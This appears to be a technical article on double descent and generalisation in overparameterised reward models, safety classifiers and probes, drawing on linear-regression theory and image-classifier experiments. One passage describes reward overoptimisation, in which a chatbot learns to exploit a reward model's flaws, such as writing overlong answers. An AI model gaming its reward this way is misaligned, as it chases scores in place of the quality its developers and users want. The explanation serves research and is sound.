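# Double descent and generalisation in overparameterised reward models and safety classifiers

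## Reward models, safety classifiers and the double descent curve

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error on new data changes as the model grows. The error first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit all of its training examples, then falls again as the model gets larger. Error can follow the same curve as training continues. For decades, textbooks taught only the first fall and the rise, and advised stopping at the low point between them, so the second fall attracted wide attention when researchers named the pattern in 2019.

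Double descent matters for AI safety because developers use neural networks to check other AI systems. In this section, a judge is any model trained to score or classify an AI system's inputs or outputs. Many judges have billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and developers fit them to labels that are scarce by comparison and often wrong. If the second fall in test error applied to judges, their size would protect them from overfitting these labels. Whether it applies depends on what a judge is and what the curve measures.

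### Three kinds of judge

A reward model gives a response a single number, higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use it to train chatbots. The chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a widely used method. The researchers took a trained language model, removed the final layer, which turns its internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the rest to output one number.

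The training data are comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks one as better. Training then lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons and which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for such data:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would choose the first response. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so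 a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

The loss never reaches zero, because widening the gap between the scores of the two responses always lowers it further. It is therefore sensible to say that a reward model fits its data when it ranks every training pair as labelled, including pairs labelled by mistake. Some data sets make this impossible for a network of any size. No scores can satisfy two annotators who disagreed about the same pair, or a cycle of labels in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each pair occurs only once and shares no responses with other pairs, a large enough network can fit any labels.

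A safety classifier, or guard model, labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless so that an operator can block the harmful ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built one. They collected over 1.19 million examples and fine-tuned language models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters to output the right label. The team labelled the unlabelled examples by a vote among several Qwen models, which reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a validation set with human labels. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) Even with such good agreement, a million examples could still include many thousands of errors, and the team acknowledge that noise remained. They later relabelled each half of the data with models trained on the other half, and added a third label, "controversial",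 for content on which reasonable policies differ. Label noise includes both wrong labels and labels that another annotator would have given differently.

A probe is far smaller. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe uses them to classify the text without changing the language model. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes that detect harmful content from the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The probes have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the language model, and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks.

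Guard models and reward models usually have many more parameters than labels. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that lists the training data of several guard models, Meta's first Llama Guard had 7 billion parameters and 13,997 training examples, or about half a million parameters per label. The largest Qwen3Guard has about 6,700 per label. Reward models can have more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, but the 8-billion-parameter versions still have about 300 parameters per comparison. By parameter count alone, all of these models are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit every training example.

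### The classical curve and the second fall

Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples it wasn't trained on. A very small model does badly on both because it is too rigid to follow the real pattern. As the model grows, both errors fall. Past some size, the model starts to fit accidents of the training sample, such as wrong labels, and test error rises while training error keeps falling. This rise in test error is a sign of overfitting. Plotted against model size, test error forms a U, and the classical advice was to choose the size at the bottom. On this view, a model with zero training error has overfit. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model and its training procedure can just fit every training label.

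Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, produces the whole curve with polynomials instead of a neural network. He fits polynomials of increasing degree to 51 evenly spaced points on a smooth S-shaped function. The fit improves up to about degree 20. Then the polynomials begin to swing wildly between the points near both ends of the interval. The largest error exceeds ten million at degree 50, where a polynomial has exactly the 51 coefficients it needs to pass through all 51 points. Above degree 50, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the points. Trefethen's software picks one by a rule that favours small coefficients, and the error falls again as the degree rises to 58.

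Trefethen's data contain no noise, so the error can peak even without wrong labels. The error falls again after the peak, but he remarks that the high-degree polynomials are not very close to the function and that more targeted methods do better on a problem this simple.

Double descent can appear as model size, training time or the amount of data increases. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues studied these model-wise, epoch-wise and sample-wise forms in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), using image classifiers and translation models. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. In the epoch-wise form, the network was held fixed, and test error could fall, rise around the time the network fitted its last labels, and fall again as training went on. In the sample-wise form, more data can increase test error. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so adding data moves the peak in test error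 towards larger models, and a model that was well past the peak can end up at it. In one translation experiment, 4.5 times as much data made test performance worse. Nakkiran and colleagues relate all three forms to effective model complexity, the number of examples a given training procedure can fit.

### From 1989 to a name

The peak was known before double descent had a name. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in artificial data by varying the number of training examples for a linear classifier. Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result in 1990. In 2000 Duin published similar curves for real data, this time varying the number of features, the measured properties that a classifier works from. All three used the minimum-norm solution, which is the parameter setting with the smallest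 weights among those that fit the data exactly. Some of these early papers also include methods with no peak. For example, the linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, improved steadily.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, combined the classical U-shaped curve and the second fall in test error into one curve, called it double descent, and showed it in several families of model. Their clearest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training sets only the final weights. As they added random features, test error followed the U and then rose sharply. At 10,000 features, one for each image, the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, to below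 the lowest point of the U.

The weights were also largest at the peak and shrank after it, and Belkin and colleagues based their explanation on this. At the threshold, the model has barely enough features to fit the data exactly, so it has to put enormous weights on features that hardly matter. Each additional feature enlarges the set of exact fits. The procedure picks the fit with the smallest weights, which tends to be the smoothest, and smooth functions suit most real problems.

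Double descent also appeared in ordinary neural networks. When a network with a single hidden layer was trained on 4,000 images of digits, its test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. That is 4,000 examples times ten, because the network has a separate output for each digit. Random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees, gave similar curves. The random-feature experiments covered five data sets of images, speech and text.

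By this arithmetic, a judge with a single output needs about as many parameters as it has labels, and Llama Guard has half a million times that number. But Belkin and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training once error on held-out data stops falling. This early stopping is a form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, and it can flatten or hide the peak. They also estimated that fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand categories, might take a billion parameters. Many image networks of the time were smaller, and the old U-shaped curve was still the better guide for them.

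Reward models also differ from these experiments in their loss function. They minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, whereas Belkin and colleagues minimised squared error. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) argues that the emergence and shape of double descent depend crucially on the loss function, which is consistent with the absence of a peak for the support vector machine. Theory does not yet establish whether the results carry over to reward models. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) treats the curve as rigorously understood for linear regression and closely related models, but as more complex for deep networks. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) says its cause is still not well understood in full generality.

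### Held-out data and unfamiliar data

In all this work, test error means error on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are set aside before training. Belkin and colleagues explicitly assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution. This assumption may not hold for a judge in use, because next month's prompts may come from other users, in other languages, or from people who are trying to get past the filter. Data from a different source than the training data are called out of distribution.

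In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. A judge can still fail if it relies on a spurious correlation, where a feature goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The Qwen team tried to prevent one kind of spurious correlation by pairing the request "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

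Careful evaluations report the two kinds of error separately. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on fewer comparisons, reports accuracy on held-out pairs from its training source separately from results on an outside benchmark. The difference can be large. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one data set did not carry over to another.

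### Four claims in one inference

An argument for making reward models and safety classifiers larger or training them longer combines four claims: these models are huge, their size puts them past the double descent peak in test error, making them larger can only help, and training them longer can only help. Evidence for one of these claims provides little support for the next.

1. **Judges are past the peak.** Parameter counts favour this, but training habits count against it. OpenAI's researchers found that their reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch, and a developer who stops there may leave many training pairs in the wrong order. An enormous network with brief training can still be short of the threshold.

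2. **Error past the peak is lower than it was before the peak.** In the digit experiment it was. Nothing in the shape of the curve requires it, though, and Zhao stresses that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better. How far the second fall goes depends on the noise in the labels, the strength of the real pattern, the features and the training method.

3. **The lower error holds on new kinds of input.** Held-out error cannot establish this. Two judges that both fit every training label may rely on different features, and may agree on held-out data while they disagree on unfamiliar prompts.

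4. **The lower error holds when developers optimise a system against the judge.** A chatbot trained to raise its score moves towards responses unlike those that annotators compared, and so towards the ones that the reward model overrates. Pushed far enough, this becomes overoptimisation, in which the score goes on rising while true quality falls. Zhao gives the example of length: if annotators often preferred the more detailed of two answers, a reward model may pick up length as a sign of quality, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that are longer than anyone wants.

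## Linear regression, where the curve can be calculated

Linear regression is simple enough that its double descent curve has a formula. A training set has n examples, each with p numerical features and a label that is a weighted sum of those features plus random noise. The aim is to recover the weights. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues derived the error of the recovered weights when n and p are both large.

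The simplest case has isotropic features, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The signal strength r² is the sum of the squared true weights, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and γ = p/n is the ratio of features to examples. The interpolation threshold is at γ = 1.

When there are fewer features than examples, no weights match every noisy label, so least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights match every label, and Hastie and colleagues study the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce the error, reaches this solution on its own if the weights start at zero.

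The excess error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the noise-free label, on new examples from the same source:

excess error = σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

excess error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

A model that ignores its data and always predicts zero has an excess error of r², which makes a useful yardstick.

Below the threshold, all of the error comes from noise. Above it, the first term is the bias, the part of the signal that the fit misses. In a space with p dimensions, n examples cover only n directions. The minimum-norm solution has no weight in the other directions, so on average it captures a share n/p of the signal. The second term is the variance, the error that comes from fitting noise. It shrinks as features are added, because the fit can spread the noise over more, smaller weights. With isotropic features, the bias rises as features are added,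 so the second descent comes entirely from the falling variance.

### Why the variance explodes

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains the peak by adding examples one at a time. With 1,000 features, each new example has a squared length of about 1,000, and part of it lies in directions that earlier examples already cover. To match the new label without changing the predictions on earlier examples, the weights can change only in the directions that are new. The squared size of this change is the squared mismatch on the new label divided by the squared length of the new part. After 500 examples, that squared length is about 500 and the change is small. After 990 examples it is about 10, and after 999 it is about 1. By then, ordinary noise in one label can move the weights far from their correct values, which in turn makes the mismatch on the next label larger.

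Past 1,000 examples there are no new directions left. The model can no longer match every label, and further examples average the noise out.

The bias above the threshold also depends on the starting weights. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) analyses the threshold as a phase transition in training. Below the threshold, the starting weights eventually stop mattering, but above it, training never changes the weights in directions that no example covers, so they keep their starting values in those directions. Starting from random weights with total squared size s², instead of zero, raises the bias from r²(1 − 1/γ) to (r² + s²)(1 − 1/γ). By the same arithmetic, starting close to the true weights would reduce the bias, which matters for reward models and guard models because they usually start from trained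 language models.

Li and Goldenfeld also found that training takes longer to settle as γ approaches 1. Exactly at the threshold, the error keeps growing with training time, which is one reason early stopping can flatten the peak.

### When more data makes the error worse

Suppose there are 1,000 features, the signal strength is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The formula gives these errors as the number of examples grows:

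| Examples | Features per example | Bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 750 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 909 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 990 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 24.75 | 24.76 |
| 1,100 | 0.91 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1,333 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

This is sample-wise double descent. Going from 500 examples to 909 more than triples the error, which doesn't return to its earlier level until 1,333 examples. Between 750 and 1,250 examples, the fitted model is worse than one that always predicts zero. The lowest error with more features than examples is 0.75, at 500 examples. That is three times the error with 2,000 examples, so overparameterising past the peak is a poor substitute for ample data.

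Label noise determines how wide the bad region is. If the noise variance were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the error would keep falling until 900 examples and then rise. If the noise were as strong as the signal, the minimum-norm fit would be worse than predicting zero for any number of features past the threshold.

Real features are rarely isotropic, so the error can peak in unexpected places. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) simulated a regression with 30 features, 15 of which had ten times the variance of the others. The error peaked at about 15 examples and again at 30. The threshold also differs for linear classifiers, which only have to put each example on the correct side of a boundary.

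### Data that favour the second descent

In the isotropic case, the lowest error overall is on the underparameterised side. Hastie and colleagues describe two changes to the data that can move this minimum to the overparameterised side.

A linear model is misspecified when the label depends partly on features the model doesn't have. The missing part acts as extra noise, even if every label is correct. In a reward model, an annotator's personal taste would have this effect if nothing in the text reveals it. Under misspecification, adding features brings in more of the missing signal, so bias and variance can both fall after the peak.

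How much this helps depends on how quickly new features capture the signal. Hastie and colleagues let the missing share shrink as a power of 1 + γ. With a missing share of 1/(1 + γ) and the same signal and noise as in the table, the underparameterised model never beats predicting zero. Past the peak, the error falls to about 0.94 at six features per example and then rises again. The second descent goes lower than the first, but its minimum is only about 6% below the error of predicting zero.

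The more favourable case is a latent-space model, in which a few hidden variables determine the label and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise. In the examples that Hastie and colleagues plot, with 20 hidden variables, the error keeps falling as features are added beyond the threshold, and it is lowest when the number of features is unlimited.

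Random features can behave in either way. When Belkin and colleagues used them on images of digits, the second descent reached a lower error than the first. But Hastie and colleagues proved that random features with no linear relation to the underlying inputs, of one particular kind, give the same error as isotropic features if the true weights have no preferred direction. Features that do have a linear part resemble the latent-space model. The result depends on whether the signal lies in the directions where the features vary most. For a judge, that depends on how well the network's features line up with what annotators care about.

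### A penalty that removes the peak

Ridge regression penalises large weights by adding a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. The fit no longer has to match every label, and it avoids the very large weights that cause the peak.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that for isotropic Gaussian features the best penalty λ is pσ²/r², whatever the number of examples. In the example above, it is 250. With this penalty, Hastie and colleagues' formula for ridge regression gives an error of 0.64 at 500 examples, 0.43 at 909 and 0.18 at 2,000. Adding data never increases the error if the penalty is at least this large. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that, in a similar setting where the model uses a random subset of directions in a larger space, larger models are never worse if each has its own best penalty.

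The best penalty λ depends on the noise and the signal, which a developer doesn't know. The developer can instead choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model without one example, tests it on that example, and repeats this for every example. For isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ this way gives the same error as the best λ when the data set is large. The guarantee applies to new examples from the same source and would not hold if the distribution of inputs changed.

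Tuning also changes which model size is best. In one misspecified example, Hastie and colleagues found that the tuned model had its lowest error at about one feature per example, where the unpenalised model had its highest error.

The result has exceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a data set in which 98% of examples have perfectly reliable labels and the other 2% have labels that are pure noise. Going from one training example to two raises the error of the best ridge fit from just under 8.16 to about 8.18. The same penalty applies to every example, and the heavy penalty needed for the noisy ones harms the fit to the clean ones. The increase is tiny, but harmful-content labels may have a similar structure, since annotators agree on most items and disagree about a few.

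The evidence outside the theory is experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100 without adding label noise. Networks with little or no penalty showed double descent as they grew. With the best penalty at each size, the error fell almost steadily. No single penalty was best for every size, so a developer who tunes the penalty on a small model and reuses it on a larger one has no assurance that the error will keep falling as the model grows.

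Averaging over many models may also help. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* attributes much of the peak to relying on one best-fitting model. In its cleanest test, image networks were trained on completely random labels, so the best possible prediction gave all ten classes equal probability, for a loss of 2.30. Near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.66, while averaging over eight sampling runs gave a loss of 2.30. But the sampling method also penalised large weights, and an average of 16 ordinarily trained networks still got worse on the way to the peak, so averaging alone may not explain the whole improvement.

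### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy labels exactly and still predicting new data well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it needs only a flexible model, a requirement that the model fit the data, and a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. He credits Bartlett and colleagues with showing in 2020 that linear regression can overfit benignly. They analysed the minimum-norm solution and how the variance of the features is spread across directions.

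A small calculation shows what the data must look like. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the signal lies entirely in 10 strong directions, each with a variance of 1. Another 100,000 weak directions have a variance of 0.0001 each. The minimum-norm solution matches every label, including the noise. It fits the signal through the strong directions and most of the noise through the weak ones, where the noise is spread so thinly that it hardly affects new predictions.

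With k strong directions and N weak ones, noise adds about σ²(k/n + n/N) to the excess error, which is 0.005 for a noise variance of 0.25. If the same number of features were isotropic, the fit would miss nearly all of the signal, and the excess error would be about 0.99 times the signal strength.

Overfitting is benign in this example because there are far fewer strong directions than examples and far more weak directions than examples. The total variance of the weak directions must also be small compared with the variance of one strong direction times the number of examples. The weak directions act like a ridge penalty, so too much variance in them would shrink the signal along with the noise. This penalty is why Hastie and colleagues found that the best explicit penalty is zero in the latent-space model with many features.

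Having more parameters than examples is therefore far from enough to make overfitting benign, and "benign" is also a matter of degree. Wilson reports a classifier that fitted every label in an image data set even as experimenters altered more and more of the labels. Its predictions on new images remained reasonable but got steadily worse.

### Whether parameter count is the right axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent in regression comes from plotting error against the wrong quantity. They prove that, past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is the same as the result of a two-step procedure, which compresses the p features into n new ones without using the labels and then fits n weights by ordinary least squares. With 10,000 examples and 50,000 features, the second step still fits only 10,000 weights. The additional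 features improve the compressed ones but give the model no more freedom to fit the labels.

Curth and colleagues repeated the digit experiment of Belkin and colleagues and varied the two quantities separately. The error followed the classical U as they fitted more weights, but only fell as they added features without fitting more weights. By switching from one to the other at different points, they could move the peak, remove it or create several. The double descent curve for decision trees contains a similar switch, because Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree and then, once it could grow no further, averaged more and more trees.

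Curth and colleagues propose the effective number of parameters as a better horizontal axis. Each prediction in these methods is a weighted sum of the training labels. To calculate the effective number, they square the weights for each prediction, add up the squares, average the totals over the inputs of interest and multiply by n, the number of training examples. A method that averages the 10 nearest examples has n/10 effective parameters. When measured on new inputs, the effective number falls as features are added past the threshold, and the error plotted against it forms a U again.

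This explains well what the extra features do, but the U is less of a discovery than it seems, because plotting error against one of its own components is bound to make the curve more orderly. For a fixed number of examples, the effective number is the variance of the predictions in different units. In the isotropic formula with 500 examples, it falls from 5,000 with 550 features to about 56 with 5,000 features, and the variance falls in the same proportion.

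Curth and colleagues also found that there is no second descent on the training inputs, because a model that fits every label exactly predicts those same labels whatever its size. Any benefit from size is therefore limited to inputs outside the training set. A reward model that has fitted a mislabelled comparison, for example, will keep ranking that pair wrongly however large it is.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to neural networks by treating training as a series of small linear steps. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on training images but fell on new ones. The calculation doesn't need labels for the new inputs, so in principle a developer could use it to check a judge on unlabelled prompts.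 But it needs gradients for every training and test example at every step, and they expect the calculation to be impractical for extremely large networks.

Wilson agrees that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, but he would replace it with a different measure, the number of parameters that the data firmly determine, estimated from the curvature of the training loss around the solution. He says that this number falls past the threshold in linear models as well as neural networks. Curth and colleagues say that it does not fall in linear regression. They are right for isotropic features, because adding features of the same variance increases the curvature of the loss in the n directions that the data cover, so the number rises towards n.

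These objections undermine the idea that a huge model is highly complex and somehow avoids the higher error that complexity should bring. The peak still appears when a model is trained without a regularisation penalty and its error is measured on new data. The objections also have little bearing on sample-wise double descent. In the worked example, the model has 1,000 parameters throughout, and collecting 409 more labels still raises the error from 0.75 to 2.59.

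## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Deep networks have no exact error formula like the one for linear regression, so researchers look for the double descent peak by training many networks and measuring each one. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues did this with image classifiers after corrupting some of the training labels. They varied the share of wrong labels to see how it changed the curve.

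The researchers used two collections of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as frogs and ships, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes. At a noise rate of 20%, each training image had a 20% chance of getting a wrong label, drawn at random from the other classes. They drew the wrong labels once, before training, so the labels stayed the same in every epoch and a network could memorise them.

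Most of the networks were versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The researchers varied its width, the number of filters in its first layers (later layers have two, four and eight times as many). The standard width is 64, and doubling it roughly quadruples the number of parameters. In the main experiments, the ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs from random starting weights, with no penalty on large weights. The researchers also trained a simpler five-layer network.

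### How label noise shapes the peak

| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as width grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10%, 15% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | five layers | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | five layers | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
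| CIFAR-100 | five layers | none | yes | no |

On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold and then fell again. Label noise of 5% was enough to turn this plateau into a peak. More noise made the peak higher and moved it towards wider networks, because a network needs more capacity to memorise more arbitrary labels. Training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images moved the peak in the same direction, for the same reason.

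Later replications locate the threshold more exactly. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found it at width 18 for ResNet-18 with 20% label noise. Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott, in *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling*, put it near width 12. A ResNet-18 of standard width has roughly 13 to 28 times as many parameters as networks of these widths, so it is well past the peak.

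Parameter count alone would have predicted the peak's position badly. In Belkin and colleagues' digit experiment, the peak came when the number of parameters was about equal to the number of training examples times the number of outputs, which for CIFAR-10 would mean 500,000 parameters. Gamba and colleagues found that their five-layer networks reached the threshold at width 15, or about 87,000 parameters in Nakkiran and colleagues' version of the design. Convolutional layers apply the same few weights across the whole image, which suits photographs so well that the networks could memorise the data with far fewer parameters.

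Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak much as Belkin and colleagues did. A network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training data, so even a few wrong labels ruin its predictions on other data. A larger network can fit the training data in many ways, and training tends to find one that predicts well despite the wrong labels. OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, said in its summary that the reasons for this tendency were not yet understood.

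Experiments with ensembles support the first half of this explanation. If predictions near the peak are unstable, combining several networks should help most there. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it did when five networks, each trained with its own set of wrong labels, voted. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues found almost the same benefit when all the networks shared one set, so most of the instability came from the random starting weights and the randomness of training, and little came from which labels were wrong. Removing the peak can take many networks. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, with 20% noise, test error stopped rising between two widths just before the peak only when the researchers averaged 32 or more ordinarily trained networks.

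### Effective model complexity

Width, training time and the number of examples all affect whether a network can fit its data. Nakkiran and colleagues combined them in one quantity, effective model complexity (EMC), which belongs to a whole training procedure and not only to a network:

EMC = the largest n for which the procedure, given n random training examples, reaches an average training error of at most ε

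Here ε is a small number. Training longer or widening the network raises the EMC. Noisier labels lower it because they are harder to fit. Older measures of complexity ignore either the labels or the training procedure, so they can't predict where the peak will be.

The researchers' hypothesis compares the EMC with the actual number of training examples:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than the number of examples, any change that raises it will lower the test error.
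- If it is sufficiently larger, any change that raises it will also lower the test error.
- If the two are about equal, a change that raises the EMC may lower or raise the test error.

Nakkiran and colleagues call this hypothesis informal. They have no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1. They do not define "sufficiently", and the width of the critical interval between the two safe regions depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand.

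The choice of ε matters when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong and a network learns the true pattern perfectly without memorising any of the wrong ones, its training error is 10%. By this definition it already fits the data, although the memorising that causes the peak has not begun. A developer who wants to know which side of the peak a judge is on would do better to check its training error on labels known to be wrong.

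The second part of the hypothesis, which would imply that very large judges are safe, has a counterexample. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that test error falls a second time and then rises again as the network gets wider if the label noise is large enough relative to the number of examples, so the best network has an intermediate width. A penalty on large weights, which removes the peak in linear regression, made this final rise worse, and so did training methods designed to resist label noise.

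### When more sentences made translation worse

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English. They trained networks of different sizes on either 4,000 or 18,000 examples, without adding wrong labels. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the network gives the correct next word a higher probability.

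The extra data lowered the curve for most sizes but also moved its peak towards larger networks. At some intermediate sizes the shift outweighed the lowering, so 4.5 times as much data produced a worse translator. On CIFAR-10 the two effects roughly cancelled out at some widths, where four times as many images brought no improvement.

When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training at the best epoch, more data always helped, though they knew of no reason why it couldn't hurt. Most of the other peaks in the study also disappeared, but ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with no added noise still had a peak at some widths. A developer who collects more labels for a judge and sees no gain could therefore check whether the model has moved closer to its threshold before concluding that the new labels are bad.

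### Early stopping or training to the end

A network of fixed size can cross the threshold during training. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Test error kept falling in the smallest networks, which never fitted their training data. It fell and then rose in medium-sized networks, which only just fitted the data by the end of training, so early stopping was best for them. It fell, rose and fell again in large networks.

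On the third curve, early stopping would usually end a large network's training before the second descent. This is a mistake only if the second minimum is lower than the first.

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) trained ResNet-18s of widths 4, 32, 64 and 92 on CIFAR-10, with the share of wrong labels ranging from 0 to 10%. They repeated each combination of width and share of wrong labels with ten random seeds.

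With no added noise, test error fell steadily at every width. The two narrower networks showed little or no second descent at any noise level. In the two wider ones, a small peak appeared at 2.5% noise, about as large as the ordinary jitter in the curve, and became clear at higher noise levels. Training to the end gave the lowest error for width 64 at noise rates of 2.5% to 5%, and for width 92 at 2.5% to 7.5%. At 10% noise, test error in both networks still fell a second time but stayed above its first minimum, so stopping early gave lower error.

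Waiting for the second descent therefore gave lower error than early stopping only in a narrow band of noise rates. The band also varied between experiments, since Nakkiran and colleagues reported that at 10% noise the final error could be lower than the first minimum. Annotators who label harmful content or choose preferred responses can easily disagree on more than 10% of items, which would favour early stopping on Stephenson and Lee's results.

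### Why error falls a second time

Stephenson and Lee explain the curve with a linear model trained by gradient descent. Such a model learns different directions in the data at different speeds, depending on how much the training examples vary along each direction. After t steps with learning rate η, the share of the signal still to be learned in a direction with variance v is

a = (1 − ηv)^t

Stephenson and Lee assume that label noise affects only the directions with high variance. If the signal in each direction has size 1 and s is the strength of the noise relative to it, the two kinds of direction contribute

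noisy direction: a² + s(1 − a)²

clean direction: a²

In both, the first term is the signal the model has not yet learned. The second term in the noisy direction is the noise it has already fitted.

A version with only two directions is enough to produce every type of curve. Let the noisy direction have a variance of 1 and the clean one a variance of 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.1. The model learns half of the noisy direction in about 7 steps and half of the clean one in about 700. The total error starts at 2 and then develops as follows:

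| Noise s | First minimum | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 2.88 | 2.00 |

In the first few steps, the model learns the signal in the fast direction, and the error falls. It then fits the noise in the same direction, and the error rises. Much later it learns the slow direction, which is free of noise, and the error falls again. In this example, the second descent appears only when s is above about 0.2, because fitting a smaller amount of noise adds too little error to cause a rise. When s is above about 1.6, early stopping works better, because learning the slow direction no longer offsets the error from fitting the noise.

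In one of two tests of the explanation on ResNet-18, Stephenson and Lee removed the fine detail from the training images, keeping only the 100 strongest patterns of variation, which account for 90% of the variance. The second descent disappeared, as expected if it comes from weak features that the network learns late. Overall accuracy also dropped, because those features are useful.

In the other test, they replaced the network's final layer at each epoch with the weights it would reach if it trained indefinitely on the current features. The peak vanished at all the noise levels they tried, up to 40%. With any noise, the modified network also had a lower error than the ordinary one, whose second descent was very slow.

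They present this second result as a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, since the modified procedure passes the threshold without a peak. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the hypothesis is only that error may rise near the threshold. But the result does show that the number of examples a procedure can fit isn't enough to predict whether a peak will occur.

In the linear model, the error falls a second time during training only when the number of features is close to the number of examples. With many more features than examples and a lot of noise, the error falls, rises and stays high. Stephenson and Lee did not see this in ResNet-18 and suspect that their networks were too small. If much larger networks behave like the linear model, a very large judge that has begun to overfit noisy labels would not recover with further training.

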